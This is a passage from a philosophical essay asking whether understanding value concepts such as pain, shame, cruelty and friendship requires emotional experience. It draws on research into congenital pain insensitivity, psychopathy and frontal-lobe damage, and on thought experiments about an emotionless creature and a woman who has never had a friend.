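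Nobody has shown that other feelings take the place of pain. The midline brain activity fits this explanation, but patients might instead work out what others feel from general knowledge, without recalling any feelings of their own. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by testing whether patients who have been bereaved judge injuries on film more accurately than equally well-informed patients who haven't.

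Either explanation counts against strong specific experientialism. The patients know which situations hurt and can recognise pain in a face, so it is hard to deny that they have the concept PAINFUL. If they can also see why hurting someone is bad, they should be able to have the concept CRUEL. Weak specific experientialists can argue that the patients' lower ratings of the film clips show an incomplete understanding. But they would have to explain why the shortfall depends on how empathic a patient is, when all the patients lack the same experience.

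General experientialists can accept all of this. They hold that people can understand one feeling through another, so their view allows for patients who understand other people's pain through grief.

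## Value judgements without feeling: the emotionless creature and psychopathy

Someone who judged values well without ever having felt an emotion would be a harder test for general experientialists. Nobody has found such a person, but philosophers have imagined one.

In their 2012 book *The Emotions*, Julien Deonna and Fabrice Teroni describe a creature without emotions who learns to make value judgements by watching how people respond to things. As Blaiklock interprets it, she can eventually judge correctly that a lion is terrifying or an action brave without seeing anyone else's reaction. Deonna and Teroni accept that she understands something. But they think she misses "the point of our evaluative practices", because she doesn't care about being decent or honourable, or about having a good sense of humour.

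Michelle Montague made a similar claim in 2016 about Data, an android in *Star Trek* whom she takes to have no emotions. Data knows which things are good and which are bad, but in Montague's view he can't really know what value and disvalue are.

Neither example is an argument yet, because neither gives someone who thinks that Data understands value a reason to change their mind.

### Whether there could be such a creature

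Blaiklock doubts that a creature with no emotions could learn so much. She would have no interests or curiosity, so he finds it hard to imagine her doing anything, let alone studying other people's value judgements. He thinks Data seems possible only because Data isn't really emotionless. Data pursues interests and concerns, and lacks only the more extreme emotions, such as fear, shame and joy.

It is also unclear how the creature would recognise new cases. Deonna and Teroni (2025), in *Can Emotions Provide Knowledge, Justification, or Understanding?*, point out that we can take offence when someone steps on our foot, reads our private emails, ignores us at work or keeps us waiting for an hour at the doctor's. These events have little in common physically. One explanation is that we group them together because they all make us angry, which the creature couldn't do. She might instead notice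 that in each case someone treats another person's body, privacy or time as unimportant. But she would probably need to see what angers other people to know which cases to compare.

Blaiklock grants that the creature is possible, so that he can ask what she would fail to understand.

### From valuing to understanding

His answer starts from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's distinction between valuing something and believing it is valuable. Scheffler believes that folk dancing, bird-watching and studying Bulgarian history are valuable, but he doesn't value any of them. He doesn't get excited about seeing a rare bird, for example. By contrast, someone who values a cat's friendship is pleased when the cat is affectionate, anxious when it is ill, and upset to discover that it spends most of its time with the neighbours.

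According to Scheffler, a person who values something believes that it is good and is susceptible to a range of emotions about it. She tends to experience those emotions as fitting and to treat facts about the thing as reasons for action. Blaiklock calls this susceptibility "emotional vulnerability" and thinks it is what distinguishes a keen bird-watcher from Scheffler.

Scheffler doesn't seem to think that the bird-watcher understands anything about the value of bird-watching that he doesn't. They share a belief, and she also has feelings. Blaiklock needs valuing to add to a person's understanding, so he turns to Deonna and Teroni's theory, on which an emotion is a felt readiness to act. In anger, people feel their bodies preparing for hostility, and in shame they feel ready to hide from others' gaze. A person with a fitting emotion therefore experiences from the inside the response that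 the situation calls for.

With this addition, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To value something is to be emotionally vulnerable to what happens to it.
2. People who have had emotions therefore know what it is like to value something, and a creature with no emotions doesn't.
3. Knowing what it is like to value something makes it intelligible why an emotion is a fitting response. Without this knowledge, a person can know only that it is fitting.
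4. Therefore, a creature with no emotions lacks part of a full understanding of value-laden concepts.

This is experientialism in its weak and general form. Blaiklock doesn't extend it to specific emotions, because he thinks people can often imagine an emotion they have never felt by drawing on ones they have. Someone who doesn't care about football may know what caring about it is like from caring about another sport. The creature has never cared about anything, so she has no such experience to draw on.

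### Whether valuing requires emotion

Some philosophers have held that valuing something is simply believing that it is valuable. If they are right, the creature values whatever she judges to be good, and the argument fails at its first step. Scheffler's example of bird-watching is a convincing reply, because he seems to believe that bird-watching is valuable without valuing it himself.

But his example shows only that valuing takes more than belief. The other requirement might be action. Suppose Data spends his evenings nursing a sick cat, gives up other plans, and treats the cat's needs as reasons, all without anxiety. He believes the cat matters and acts accordingly. Many people would say he values the cat, even though he isn't emotionally vulnerable to what happens to it.

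Blaiklock could answer that Data then has a concern, and so isn't truly emotionless. But if every steady tendency to pursue a goal counts as an emotion, whether or not anyone feels it, then the claim that nobody can value anything without emotion becomes trivially true. It would also no longer follow that a creature who values things knows what valuing is like. Blaiklock therefore needs a reason to think that caring without feeling is either impossible or not really caring.

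The second step has a smaller problem. Someone whose only emotion had been a moment's alarm at a loud noise would hardly know what it is like for a friendship to matter. So a general experientialist should probably require a fair range of emotions, including some that last.

### Understanding from reasons alone

Rationalists about value, who think we can work out what matters by reasoning, without the help of feeling, will object most strongly to Blaiklock's third step. If someone asks why you should be ashamed of reading a friend's diary, you can answer that the diary was private, your friend trusted you and she would be hurt to find out. The creature can give all these reasons too, and it is hard at first to see what the creature has left out.

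T. M. Scanlon's "buck-passing" account of value fits this objection well. According to Scanlon, the features that make a thing good or bad supply all the reasons for responding to it, and its goodness or badness isn't a further reason. Rationalists can add that a feeling of shame isn't a further reason either. Deonna and Teroni reply that this line of thought concerns how we justify value judgements. Even if emotions add nothing to the justification, they might still be necessary for understanding the concepts we use in those judgements.

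On Blaiklock's view, the creature has learned as a brute fact that shame goes with betrayals of trust. An example that Deonna and Teroni use for another purpose illustrates this. Etiquette requires us to put the fork to the left of the plate, but nothing about forks or plates explains why, whereas the human capacity for suffering explains the moral rule against harming people. If Blaiklock is right, the creature knows when people should be ashamed in the same way that we know this rule of etiquette.

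Irene may not have to be so limited. She may have understood why fear is a fitting response to thin ice before she felt afraid. The creature can likewise learn that shame makes people want to hide, and that someone who has betrayed a friend has good reason to dread being seen. Deonna and Teroni explain an emotion's fittingness by what it prepares people to do, which a person can learn from a description. Their theory, which Blaiklock borrows to defend experientialism, therefore seems just as useful to rationalists.

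Blaiklock would reply that the creature has only an outsider's explanation. An economist may say that football keeps workers refreshed, and an anthropologist that it helps people bond. Both may be right without having said what the point of a match is for the players. Similarly, the creature could explain what shame does for human beings without seeing why a particular act deserves it.

This reply is more persuasive for shame than for fear, because fear is easier to explain by the harm it helps people avoid. To see why shame makes sense, the creature has to understand why it matters what kind of friend one has been, and it is much less clear that she could learn this from a list of facts. But the comparison with football doesn't prove that she would fail, since an anthropologist who spent years talking to players could learn a great deal about what they see in the game.

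*How (Not) to Think of Emotions as Evaluative Attitudes* (Müller 2017) gives rationalists another argument, although its target is a theory of emotion. Müller thinks that we are aware that a remark is offensive before we become angry about it, and that anger is a way of acknowledging the offensiveness. Many philosophers think instead that anger makes us aware of it. If Sam is angry about Sally's remark, we can ask him why, and we expect his answer to mention something about the remark. It would make no sense to say that he is angry about the remark, but not because it seems even slightly offensive to him. So the remark must already seem offensive to Sam when he becomes angry.

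Even if awareness of value comes before emotion, as Müller argues, it doesn't follow that the creature could have the awareness and never respond with emotion. Sam may notice the insult only because he cares about how people treat him, and caring may consist partly in a readiness to feel hurt or angry. Someone can be aware of an insult before getting angry and still have needed emotions to become a person who notices insults.

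### What "intelligible" means

Much of the disagreement depends on what it takes for the fittingness of a response to be intelligible. If being able to explain why the response is fitting is enough, the creature may find our emotions as intelligible as we do. If she must also feel inclined to respond that way, she fails, but this follows trivially from Deonna and Teroni's description of her as having no emotions. The added requirement would also merge two of the five abilities, seeing why a response is fitting and being moved by the value, though people seem able to do the first without the second. Someone with severe depression may see exactly why her sister's wedding is a happy occasion and feel nothing.

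Blaiklock seems to mean something in between. A person finds shame intelligible if she knows how a betrayal looks to someone who values friendship, whether or not she feels ashamed at the moment. Valuing is always directed at something, so knowing what it is like to value friendship includes knowing how friends and their actions appear to someone who does. This improves on Goldie's account of Irene, who learned how fear feels but may have learned nothing about the ice.

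The creature would lack this knowledge. It is harder to say whether she would therefore understand SHAMEFUL less well, because her judgements match ours by stipulation and so can't reveal a difference in understanding. Her explanations might reveal one. A person who sees why shame is fitting should be able to say what would have to change for it to stop being fitting, and to defend her answer against someone who disagrees. If the creature could do this as well as we can, we would be inclined to conclude that she lacks a kind of experience but understands the shameful completely. Rationalists expect her explanations to be that good and experientialists don't, but neither side can test this because the creature is hypothetical.

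### People with psychopathy

People with psychopathy come closest to the emotionless creature. Psychopathy is a developmental disorder that involves low empathy, guilt and remorse, along with antisocial behaviour. *What can we learn about emotion by studying psychopathy?* (Marsh, 2013) reports that its extreme form affects 1–2% of the population and up to half of violent offenders. The most common diagnostic tool is a 20-item checklist devised by the psychologist Robert Hare.

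Hare interviewed an offender who said he didn't really understand what other people meant by "fear". When he robbed banks, he noticed that the tellers shook or couldn't speak, and one vomited on the money. She must have been "pretty messed up inside", he said, "but I don't know why". Hare asked how he would feel if someone pointed a gun at him. He said he would hand over the money, or look for a way to get the better of the gunman. When Hare pressed him to describe his feelings, he seemed perplexed.

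The robber's puzzlement is close to what Blaiklock predicts for someone without the relevant experience. He knows that people fear guns and can describe how they behave, but their fear doesn't fully make sense to him. However, he guessed that he would be afraid himself, and the vomiting in particular puzzled him. He was also a single offender talking about his own crimes, so his answers are weak evidence.

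Psychopathy reduces emotion but doesn't remove it. Marsh reports that fear is weaker, and that in one study two adolescents with psychopathic traits said they had never felt it. But excitement at the prospect of a reward seems to be normal or even heightened, and so does anger, especially when something frustrates the person's goals. The limited evidence suggests that disgust is normal too. When Hare asked the robber if his heart ever pounded, he answered that he wasn't a robot, and that he got "pumped up" by sex and fighting.

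People with psychopathy value things, in Blaiklock's sense. They want money and excitement, and they are angry when they don't get them. Since they know what it is like for something to matter, they aren't a counterexample to general experientialism, however well they understand morality. They are more relevant to specific experientialism, which predicts that they have a poorer grasp of concepts tied to guilt and sympathy.

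### Telling moral wrongs from broken rules

Children as young as three accept that talking in class is all right if the teacher allows it, but say hitting someone is wrong whatever the teacher says. Psychologists call talking in class a conventional wrong and hitting a moral one. Testing whether people draw this distinction is the closest thing researchers have to testing whether they see why an act is wrong. Someone who realises that hitting is wrong because it causes suffering should also realise that a teacher's permission makes no difference.

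In 1995, the psychologist James Blair published the results of such a test on people in psychiatric hospitals who had been legally classed as having psychopathic disorder. *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies* describes the study as influential and reports that the participants struggled to tell the two kinds of wrong apart. *Psychopaths and blame* reports that the sample was small and that the participants mistakenly treated too many acts as wrong regardless of what any authority says. They might, for example, judge that wearing pyjamas to a restaurant is as strictly forbidden as hitting the waiter.

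One explanation is that people who don't empathise with victims fail to see suffering as a reason independent of rules. But someone who saw only rules should have said that hitting is acceptable when the rules allow it, whereas Blair's participants tended to say that no transgression was acceptable even then. A simpler explanation is that they wanted to appear to take every rule seriously, as people in a secure hospital might.

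Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl tried to reduce such strategic answers in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (2012). They tested 109 prisoners with varying degrees of psychopathy, along with healthy people who weren't in prison, using a format that forced them to choose between the two kinds of wrong. The prisoners' total psychopathy scores didn't predict how well they did.

This result casts doubt on Blair's finding, but it doesn't show that emotion is irrelevant, because some components of psychopathy did predict performance. According to *Psychopaths and blame*, prisoners who scored higher on the emotional component did worse, as experientialists would expect. Intelligence also mattered, which suggests people can solve at least part of the task by reasoning. The forced choice also has a drawback, since a prisoner could sort the acts correctly by remembering which ones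 other people condemn most firmly, just as Deonna and Teroni's creature does.

*Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study that tried to separate people's own standards from what they think society's standards are. The participants were American online workers with different levels of psychopathy. Some said whether they personally found the actions in a series of dilemmas acceptable, and others said whether society would. The results suggested that psychopathy is associated with differences in both kinds of judgement. If this is right, some people with psychopathic traits are partly mistaken about what others condemn, and also care less about it.

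### Judging dilemmas

Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, argue that the problem in psychopathy is motivation. They gave 21 moral dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders and 23 other offenders from a Dutch forensic hospital, and to 35 healthy men. Seven dilemmas involved impersonal harm, such as flipping a switch so that a runaway trolley kills one person instead of five. The other 14 involved physical contact with the victim, such as pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley.

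All three groups were more willing to accept the impersonal harms than the personal ones. The effect size was 0.46 for the healthy men, 0.48 for the non-psychopathic offenders and 0.52 for the psychopathic offenders, where 0 means no effect and 0.5 is usually considered large. The groups didn't differ significantly in how often they endorsed the harmful act, but their emotional reactions did differ. In a separate stress test, levels of the hormone cortisol rose in the healthy men and the non-psychopathic offenders but not in the psychopathic offenders.

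Cima and colleagues conclude that normal emotional processes aren't necessary for judging moral dilemmas. But with only 14 psychopathic offenders, they could easily have missed a real difference. In 11 dilemmas involving physical contact, the harm would benefit other people. The psychopathic offenders were on average more permissive than the other groups in eight of these, and by 20 to 40 percentage points in four. These offenders were also not extreme cases, since Cima and colleagues counted anyone who scored at least 26 on Hare's checklist as psychopathic, whereas *Biomedical moral enhancement for psychopaths* gives Hare's own threshold as 30.

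Participants also had to say whether they would perform each act, and a person can say that he wouldn't push the man without having a view about why pushing him is wrong. The study is therefore evidence about the first of the five abilities, applying a concept correctly, and at most indirect evidence about the third, seeing why a response is fitting.

Other studies broadly support the view that people with psychopathy can tell right from wrong. Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) observe that research on explicit moral judgement has not found consistent deficits. The results may be inconsistent partly because a single psychopathy score combines traits with opposite effects. *Rational, emotional, or both?* examined four components of psychopathy separately and found that they had contrasting relationships with people's decisions in dilemmas.

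Dilemmas may also be the wrong kind of test. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that they test abstract principles, which people can apply without any emotion. The study separated judgements about distressing someone from judgements about physically injuring them, and found that psychopathic traits did affect people's moral judgements. Specific experientialists should expect a difference here, because a broken arm is visible, but judging how bad it is to terrify someone requires some idea of how bad terror is.

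### Damage to the frontal lobes

Psychopathy begins early in life, so studying it can't easily show whether people need moral emotions to learn what is wrong or to keep judging it afterwards. Injuries to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes, can help separate the two because they happen at different ages. According to the review *The neurobiology of moral sense*, damage there may impair feelings such as pity, shame and guilt.

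Marsh points out that most brain lesions occur in late adolescence or adulthood. Patients injured at that age grew up with their emotions intact, and much of their moral judgement seems to survive the injury. Cima and colleagues summarise earlier research in which patients with ventromedial damage were given the same dilemmas. Like healthy people, they found impersonal harms more acceptable than personal ones. They differed mainly in being more willing to endorse a repugnant act, such as pushing the man off the footbridge, when it would save more lives.

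*Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation* notes that people often recover better from brain injuries early in life, but that the opposite seems to be true of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. People injured there as children tend to behave worse towards others and show impaired moral judgement. *The Psychosocial Impact of Neurobehavioral Disability* describes two people whom Anderson and colleagues studied in 1999. Both had been injured in early childhood, and at ages 20 and 23 they lacked empathy and behaved amorally. It also cites two studies in which earlier damage led to milder intellectual problems but more severe problems with social and moral reasoning.

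*Prefrontal damage in childhood and changes in the development of personality* traces these cases back to 1948, when Ackerly and Benton described a patient with very early damage as having a "primary social defect". In most cases reported since, the child was four or younger when injured.

The contrast suggests that feeling may matter more for acquiring moral concepts than for using them. An adult who loses the capacity for guilt already knows what people should feel guilty about, just as the calm mountaineer knows which slopes are dangerous. A child who has never had the capacity has to learn this without ever feeling guilt.

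Deonna and Teroni explain how feelings could help a child learn a concept such as OFFENSIVE. Children first respond with anger to simple offences, such as being jostled. They later extend the concept to a long wait for an appointment, and eventually to political scandals in other countries. At each stage, they can ask whether the new case deserves the same kind of response. The study of congenital malformation suggests how a brain injury might interfere with this process. The ventromedial region may help people connect types of situation with their emotional tone, and adults with damage there may be able to rely on connections they made before the injury.

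The same study offers a rival explanation that has little to do with feeling. Distant parts of the brain may need a working ventromedial region in order to develop normally. A childhood injury that looks small on a scan could then disrupt a large part of the brain, including areas used for reasoning about other people, whereas an adult injury would come after those areas had developed.

Early damage also seems to affect how people learn from experience. *The neurobiology of moral sense* states that people injured before the age of 16 can be insensitive to the future consequences of their decisions, and that repeated attempts to correct their behaviour fail. A child who can't connect what she does now with what happens later will struggle to learn any rule of conduct, including rules unrelated to emotion. Her behaviour may also drive away other children, so that she misses many of the friendships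 and quarrels from which people normally learn about loyalty and cruelty.

To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to compare children who have lost mainly emotion with children who have lost mainly foresight or the ability to learn from punishment. But injuries rarely affect mainly one of these capacities, and there are few patients to study.

Psychopathy complicates the idea that people need moral feelings to acquire moral concepts. Marsh reports that its emotional traits can appear in early childhood and are highly heritable, so many people with psychopathy must have learned about right and wrong with little fear, guilt or empathy. As adults, they do about as well as other people on many tests of moral judgement.

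*Do juvenile offenders have different morals?*, published by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, reports that juvenile offenders with psychopathic traits show a wider range of abnormalities in moral reasoning than adults with such traits. The researchers don't know why, but they suggest that moral reasoning may mature with age, or that adults may be better at presenting themselves in an acceptable way. If moral reasoning matures with age, people with weak moral emotions can still learn moral concepts, but more slowly, perhaps with the help of other emotions such as anger. If the adults have only become better at giving acceptable answers, they are more like Deonna and Teroni's creature, who learned what to say by watching everyone else.

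## Friendship known only from outside

Imagine a woman called Ruth who grew up on a remote farm with her parents and no other children nearby. She loves her parents and has felt fear, anger and shame, but she has never had a friend. She has read everything written about friendship, including Aristotle, novels, memoirs and psychologists' surveys. If she makes her first friend at 40, will she understand friendship any better?

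Unlike S.M. and the emotionless creature, who lack emotions, Ruth lacks a kind of relationship. Blaiklock defines experientialism in terms of emotional experience, so a specific experientialist has to say whether friends feel something that Ruth has never felt, or whether she needs to experience the relationship itself. General experientialists should expect her to do well, because living with her parents has taught her what it is like to care about someone.

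### What a friendship is

Benton explains in *The Epistemology of Interpersonal Relations* that, for Aristotle, friends of the best kind wish each other well for the other's own sake, and both recognise this. This excludes a man who is pleasant to a colleague because he wants a promotion. It also excludes a fan who wishes a singer well for her own sake, because she has never heard of him and so can't wish him well in return. Two neighbours who secretly like each other, but each think the other is indifferent, are not yet friends either.

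The philosopher Steven Burns, whom MacLachlan (2024) quotes in *Who Do You Think You Are?*, adds that friends trust each other and want to spend time together. They also enjoy each other's company and find each other useful, but he considers these side issues.

Other philosophers, including Niko Kolodny and Samuel Scheffler, emphasise that a relationship can itself give people reasons to act. If a friend and a stranger are both in hospital, you have a reason to visit your friend that you don't have to visit the stranger, even if the stranger is lonelier and nicer. Open for Debate's *Friendship and Understanding* (2024) takes an example from the film *You Hurt My Feelings*. Don could reasonably refuse to read an acquaintance's manuscript, but he would let his partner Beth down by refusing to read hers.

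In the film, Beth is also hurt to overhear that Don thinks her book is no good. Some philosophers believe that friends owe each other a favourable opinion, even when the evidence doesn't support it. Croce and Jope disagree in *Understanding Friendship*, because they think good friends ought to see the truth about each other, which bias would prevent. Ruth could follow this debate and take a side, so she understands at least a good deal about friendship.

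### What Ruth learned from the library

Drawing the right inferences should be the easiest of the five abilities for Ruth. She knows that if Ann is Beth's friend, then Beth is Ann's friend, and that Ann's other friends may be strangers to Beth. She can also infer that someone who visits a sick neighbour only in the hope of an inheritance is not being a friend to him.

She can apply the concept to simple cases too, and perhaps to difficult ones. MacLachlan discusses a short story by Alice Munro, "Differently", about two married women, Georgia and Maya, who become close by confiding in each other. Georgia has an affair, and when it goes badly, her lover goes to Maya to talk about it. Maya sleeps with him. Georgia never speaks to Maya again, although Maya begs her to make up.

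Burns and MacLachlan think that Georgia betrayed the friendship, though it is more natural to say that Maya did. Georgia had always known that Maya took sex lightly, and admired her partly for it. The lover had heard of Maya only because Georgia gossiped about her, which Georgia knew was a betrayal and later concealed. Ruth could find these details in the story and weigh them as well as any other reader. Disagreeing with MacLachlan wouldn't show that she lacked the concept, since people with plenty of friends also disagree about such cases.

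But the task may be easier in stories than in life, because Munro has already chosen which remarks and silences to include. If Ruth watched two strangers in a café, she would have to notice for herself that one was teasing the other affectionately. The patients who can't feel pain knew from descriptions which injuries hurt, but they underestimated the pain when they had to judge it from film. Ruth might have a similar weakness, although she could probably improve with practice.

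Ruth can see why many responses to friends are fitting, because they resemble responses she has had to her parents. Benton draws on the philosopher Adrienne Martin's account of placing hope in another person. If that person fails you, you may feel let down by them, which differs from being disappointed that something didn't happen. Benton holds that the richest forms of this feeling make sense only between people who know each other. Ruth's father once forgot a promise to her, so she understands why someone would feel let down by a friend.

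But Ruth's parents are a poor guide to the role of choice in friendship, because she and they didn't choose each other. MacLachlan observes that friends are probably the first people we choose to trust with things about ourselves. Someone whose friend stops calling may feel that a person who once chose her has changed their mind. Ruth can explain this feeling, but nothing in her own life closely resembles it. If Blaiklock is right that people need the relevant experience to find a response intelligible, Ruth's understanding is most likely to be incomplete here.

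Ruth doesn't know what it is like to have a friend. MacLachlan borrows the idea of "self-disclosing trust" from Laurence Thomas, who thinks it distinguishes friendship from family and romantic love. Friends trust each other enough to reveal something, and revealing it makes them trust each other more. Besides exchanging secrets, they let themselves be seen on a bad day or during a stressful phone call. Thomas compares learning about yourself from a friend to speaking a language with native speakers, and learning about yourself by reflection to practising it in a classroom. The comparison also suits Ruth's knowledge of friendship. A diligent classroom student understands the language, though she may be slow and miss some jokes, and weak experientialists would describe Ruth similarly.

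Finally, friendship can move Ruth in some ways. She might go to great trouble to reconcile two cousins who had been close, or long for a friend herself. But she has never acted for the sake of a friend, because she has never had one. This doesn't seem to be a failure of understanding, since a person who had never made a promise could still understand why people should keep their promises.

### Meeting someone known only from reports

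Eleonore Stump, a philosopher of religion, adapted Jackson's story of Mary to knowledge of people. Stump's Mary has never met her mother. She knows many facts about her mother, such as what she looks like and how she behaves, but only from third-person reports. We can suppose she also knows that her mother loves her. Stump thinks it obvious that Mary learns something when they meet.

What she learns is less obvious. She may only find out what it is like to be with her mother, much as Jackson's Mary finds out what it is like to see red. But Stump thinks the daughter also comes to know her mother. Stump's 2010 book *Wandering in Darkness* calls factual knowledge "Dominican" and the kind the daughter gains "Franciscan", after the two religious orders. According to *Alfred Schutz and the Second-Person Experience*, Stump insists that nobody can adequately express knowledge of a person as knowledge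 that something is the case.

A change to the story supports Stump's distinction. Suppose an actress takes the mother's place and Mary doesn't notice. Mary would feel the same as if the woman were her mother, and would learn what such a reunion is like, but she still wouldn't know her mother. So knowing a person takes more than having had a certain kind of experience, and what Mary learns in the original story isn't only about herself.

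In *Modes of Knowing* (2009), Stump defines a "second-person experience" as one that meets three conditions: one person is aware of another as a person, the contact is direct (no third person relays it), and the other person is conscious. Email counts as direct contact. So does spying, since Stump thinks Polonius has a second-person experience of Hamlet when he hides and watches Hamlet talk to his mother.

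Stump also argues that stories can convey some of what we learn in this way. A good story, unlike a plot summary, gives readers some of the experience they would have had if they had been there watching the characters. If she is right, Ruth is better off than Stump's Mary, because Ruth's novels have given her some acquaintance with how friends treat each other, even if her psychology surveys haven't. But the novels put her in Polonius's position, watching other people's relationships from behind a curtain.

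Stump cites research on autism by the developmental psychologist Peter Hobson to show that knowing a person differs from knowing facts. One child may know that someone is sad because a trusted adult has said so, while another sees the sadness in the person's face. These seem to be different ways of knowing, but the research is a weak basis for a theory of friendship. Stump describes autistic children as severely impaired in their ability to know people, although many autistic people have close friends. She also relies on the idea that we understand others through mirror neurons, brain cells that are active both when we do something and when we see someone else do it. Scientists have since disputed how much these cells explain, but Stump's story about Mary doesn't depend on them or on the autism research.

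### Whether knowing a person is a kind of knowledge

Many languages have separate verbs for knowing a fact and knowing a person, such as *wissen* and *kennen* in German. English uses "know" for both, but Benton, in *Epistemology Personalized*, shows that the two uses work differently. Suppose Sue is the head of the department and Mark doesn't realise this. If he knows Sue personally, he still knows the head of the department, but if he merely knows who Sue is, it doesn't follow that he knows who the head of the department is.

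Benton argues that two people know each other personally only if each has addressed the other, or otherwise treated them as a "you", and each has responded. Suppose Juan and Julia have sat on the same large committee for years. They have heard each other speak and know a lot about each other, but they have never had a conversation, so they don't know each other personally. A biographer doesn't know her subject personally either, even if she has discovered more facts about him than he knew himself. Pen pals can know each other personally without having met.

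Benton's definition is stricter than Stump's because it requires both people to take part, so watching someone from behind a curtain isn't enough. Stump allows that we can know fictional characters and people who have died, but Benton thinks we can know neither, since they can't know us. On his view, Ruth hasn't come to know anyone through her novels.

Some philosophers deny that knowing a person is a kind of knowledge. Katalin Farkas considers it a topic for the study of relationships, not for the theory of knowledge. One of Benton's own examples seems to support Farkas. If your friend gets amnesia and forgets you, Benton says, you no longer know her, although you remember everything about her. But nothing has changed in your mind, so it seems more natural to say that you have lost a relationship than that you have lost knowledge.

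Benton replies with a case in which Tom has promised to do something by a certain time, and the time has passed. Jill and Sam have the same evidence about how reliable Tom is, but only Jill knows him personally. Benton thinks Jill can reasonably believe for longer than Sam that Tom will keep his word. If Sam asks her why, she can answer, "Because I know Tom." If knowing Tom affects what Jill can reasonably believe, it seems to play the same role as knowledge.

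This case assumes that Jill and Sam have the same evidence, which is hard to believe. Jill has probably noticed many things about Tom that she couldn't put into words, such as how he sounds when he means what he says, and her trust may depend on these impressions. If so, she knows more than Sam, but her extra knowledge consists of many small facts, and we don't need a special kind of knowledge to explain her trust. Even then, a person can learn things from a friendship that would be difficult to learn from a report.

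Whichever of them is right, knowing people is different from understanding them. Benton imagines a conman, Conrad, who spends a lot of time with Beatrice and lies to her about almost everything. Benton thinks Beatrice does know Conrad, since they have talked and responded to each other. But she understands him badly, while the biographer who never met her subject may understand him very well. So Stump's Mary could come to know her mother without understanding her any better.

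Friendship seems to require both. Croce and Jope hold that the less two people understand each other, the less good their friendship can be. Understanding a friend, on their view, involves seeing how that person's experiences, values and quirks fit together. Ruth has no friends, so she has no such understanding of a friend. But nobody has it of other people's friends either, and we don't normally conclude from this that people fail to understand friendship.

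Something about friendship might still be knowable only to the people in it. Benton discusses a puzzle that the philosopher Richard Sharvy published in 1974. Lucy writes "Lucy was here" on a rock in a forest while Benjamin secretly watches. Benjamin then writes that he was there too, while Lucy secretly watches him. As they continue, Lucy comes to know that Benjamin knows that she is there, and so on. Then they come face to face, and each learns something much simpler, which they could put as "We see each other". A bystander could learn that Lucy sees Benjamin while he sees her, but couldn't learn what Lucy and Benjamin would express with the word "we".

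When Aristotle says that friends recognise each other's goodwill, he may mean recognition of this kind. Ruth has read about thousands of pairs of friends, but always as a bystander. Still, the bystander and the couple in the forest may know the same fact in different ways, as most physicalists say about Mary and red. Ruth has also often thought "we" with her parents, so she only has to imagine thinking it with a friend.

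### Outsiders and thick concepts

Ruth is like an outsider trying to follow how a community uses a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. FRIENDSHIP is arguably such a concept, and LOYAL certainly is. Philosophers disagree about how much of either an outsider could understand.

In 1981 John McDowell doubted that someone could follow a community's use of such a concept without seeing why the community cares about it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* calls this his "disentangling argument". Applied to loyalty, it goes roughly as follows:

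1. People call very different acts loyal. One friend lends you money, and another refuses because you would gamble it away. One defends you in public, and another tells you in private that you were wrong.
2. These acts may have nothing in common that anyone could describe without using evaluative words.
3. An outsider who doesn't see what people value in loyalty therefore has no pattern to follow, and can't tell which new acts they would call loyal.
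4. So nobody can separate the concept into a description, which the outsider could learn, and an evaluation added to it.

The idea in the second step is called shapelessness. *Shapelessness and the Thick* (Roberts 2011) uses the disentangling argument to clarify the claim that thick concepts can't be broken down into simpler parts.

Bernard Williams agreed that an outsider has to grasp what people care about, but thought she could do so without caring about it herself. A sympathetic observer, such as an anthropologist, can imagine her way into a community's outlook and learn to use its concepts correctly without adopting its values. A. W. Moore describes this as the difference between a disengaged and an engaged grasp of a concept. A person with a disengaged grasp can tell when others would apply the concept and understand them when they do. Someone with an engaged grasp is also prepared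 to use it in her own thinking and live by it.

Moore's *Williams on Ethics Knowledge and Reflection* illustrates thick concepts with infidelity. To accuse someone of infidelity is to criticise them, but the accusation is mistaken if they broke no relevant agreement. An anthropologist who disapproved of marriage could learn to recognise infidelity and know what people think is wrong with it, while refusing to condemn anyone for it. She would have a disengaged grasp of the concept.

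Other philosophers think description and evaluation can be separated. Elstein and Hurka (2009) trace this idea to philosophers including Henry Sidgwick and W. D. Ross, who assumed that a few thin concepts, such as GOOD and RIGHT, could express every moral judgement. On this view, to call an act loyal might be to say that the person stood by someone and that the act is good for that reason.

Philosophers who hold this view can answer McDowell in two ways. An outsider might learn to recognise loyal acts from enough examples, even if nobody could write down what they have in common. Or the description might be incomplete, so that LOYAL means something like "standing by a friend in whatever way is good for the friend". To apply this, an outsider would have to judge what is good for someone, which explains why she can't do without evaluation, but the concept would still consist of a description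 and a thin evaluation. Blomberg (2007), in *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument*, defends a different group of McDowell's opponents, the non-cognitivists, who think that moral judgements express attitudes rather than beliefs. He claims that the argument assumes too much about what they have to accept.

The second reply seems more convincing to me because it accepts McDowell's point about outsiders without accepting his conclusion about concepts. But neither his argument nor the replies to it show that Ruth is missing anything. Unlike McDowell's outsider, she sees why people value loyalty, and she values it herself. She also differs from Williams's observer, who stands outside the community's values, because she shares them.

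Someone can also have the experience without the values. A retired spy who once had close friends may have decided that friendship is a weakness and resolved never to let anyone get close. He knows what friendship is like, but in Moore's terms his grasp of the concept has become disengaged. Ruth is prepared to live by the concept but has had no opportunity to. McDowell's argument would count against her only if seeing the point of friendship required having had a friend, which is what experientialists need to prove.

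### Why friendship is harder than fear

Irene's first fear came all at once on the ice, so Goldie could compare her understanding of danger before and after it. Ruth will have no such moment. Suppose she has a pleasant conversation with a woman called Ada on a train. By the end of the journey, she doesn't yet have a friend. Trust grows slowly, as Thomas points out, and it may take years of shared meals and quarrels before either would call the other a close friend.

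During those years Ruth will learn more than what friendship feels like, such as how Ada takes criticism and which of her own habits annoy other people. If she understands friendship better at the end, it will be hard to tell whether that is because of what she felt or because of the information she gained. A philosopher can stipulate that Mary knew all the physical facts before she saw red, but it is much less clear what it would mean to know all the facts about friendship before having a friend, since so many of them concern how two particular people get along.

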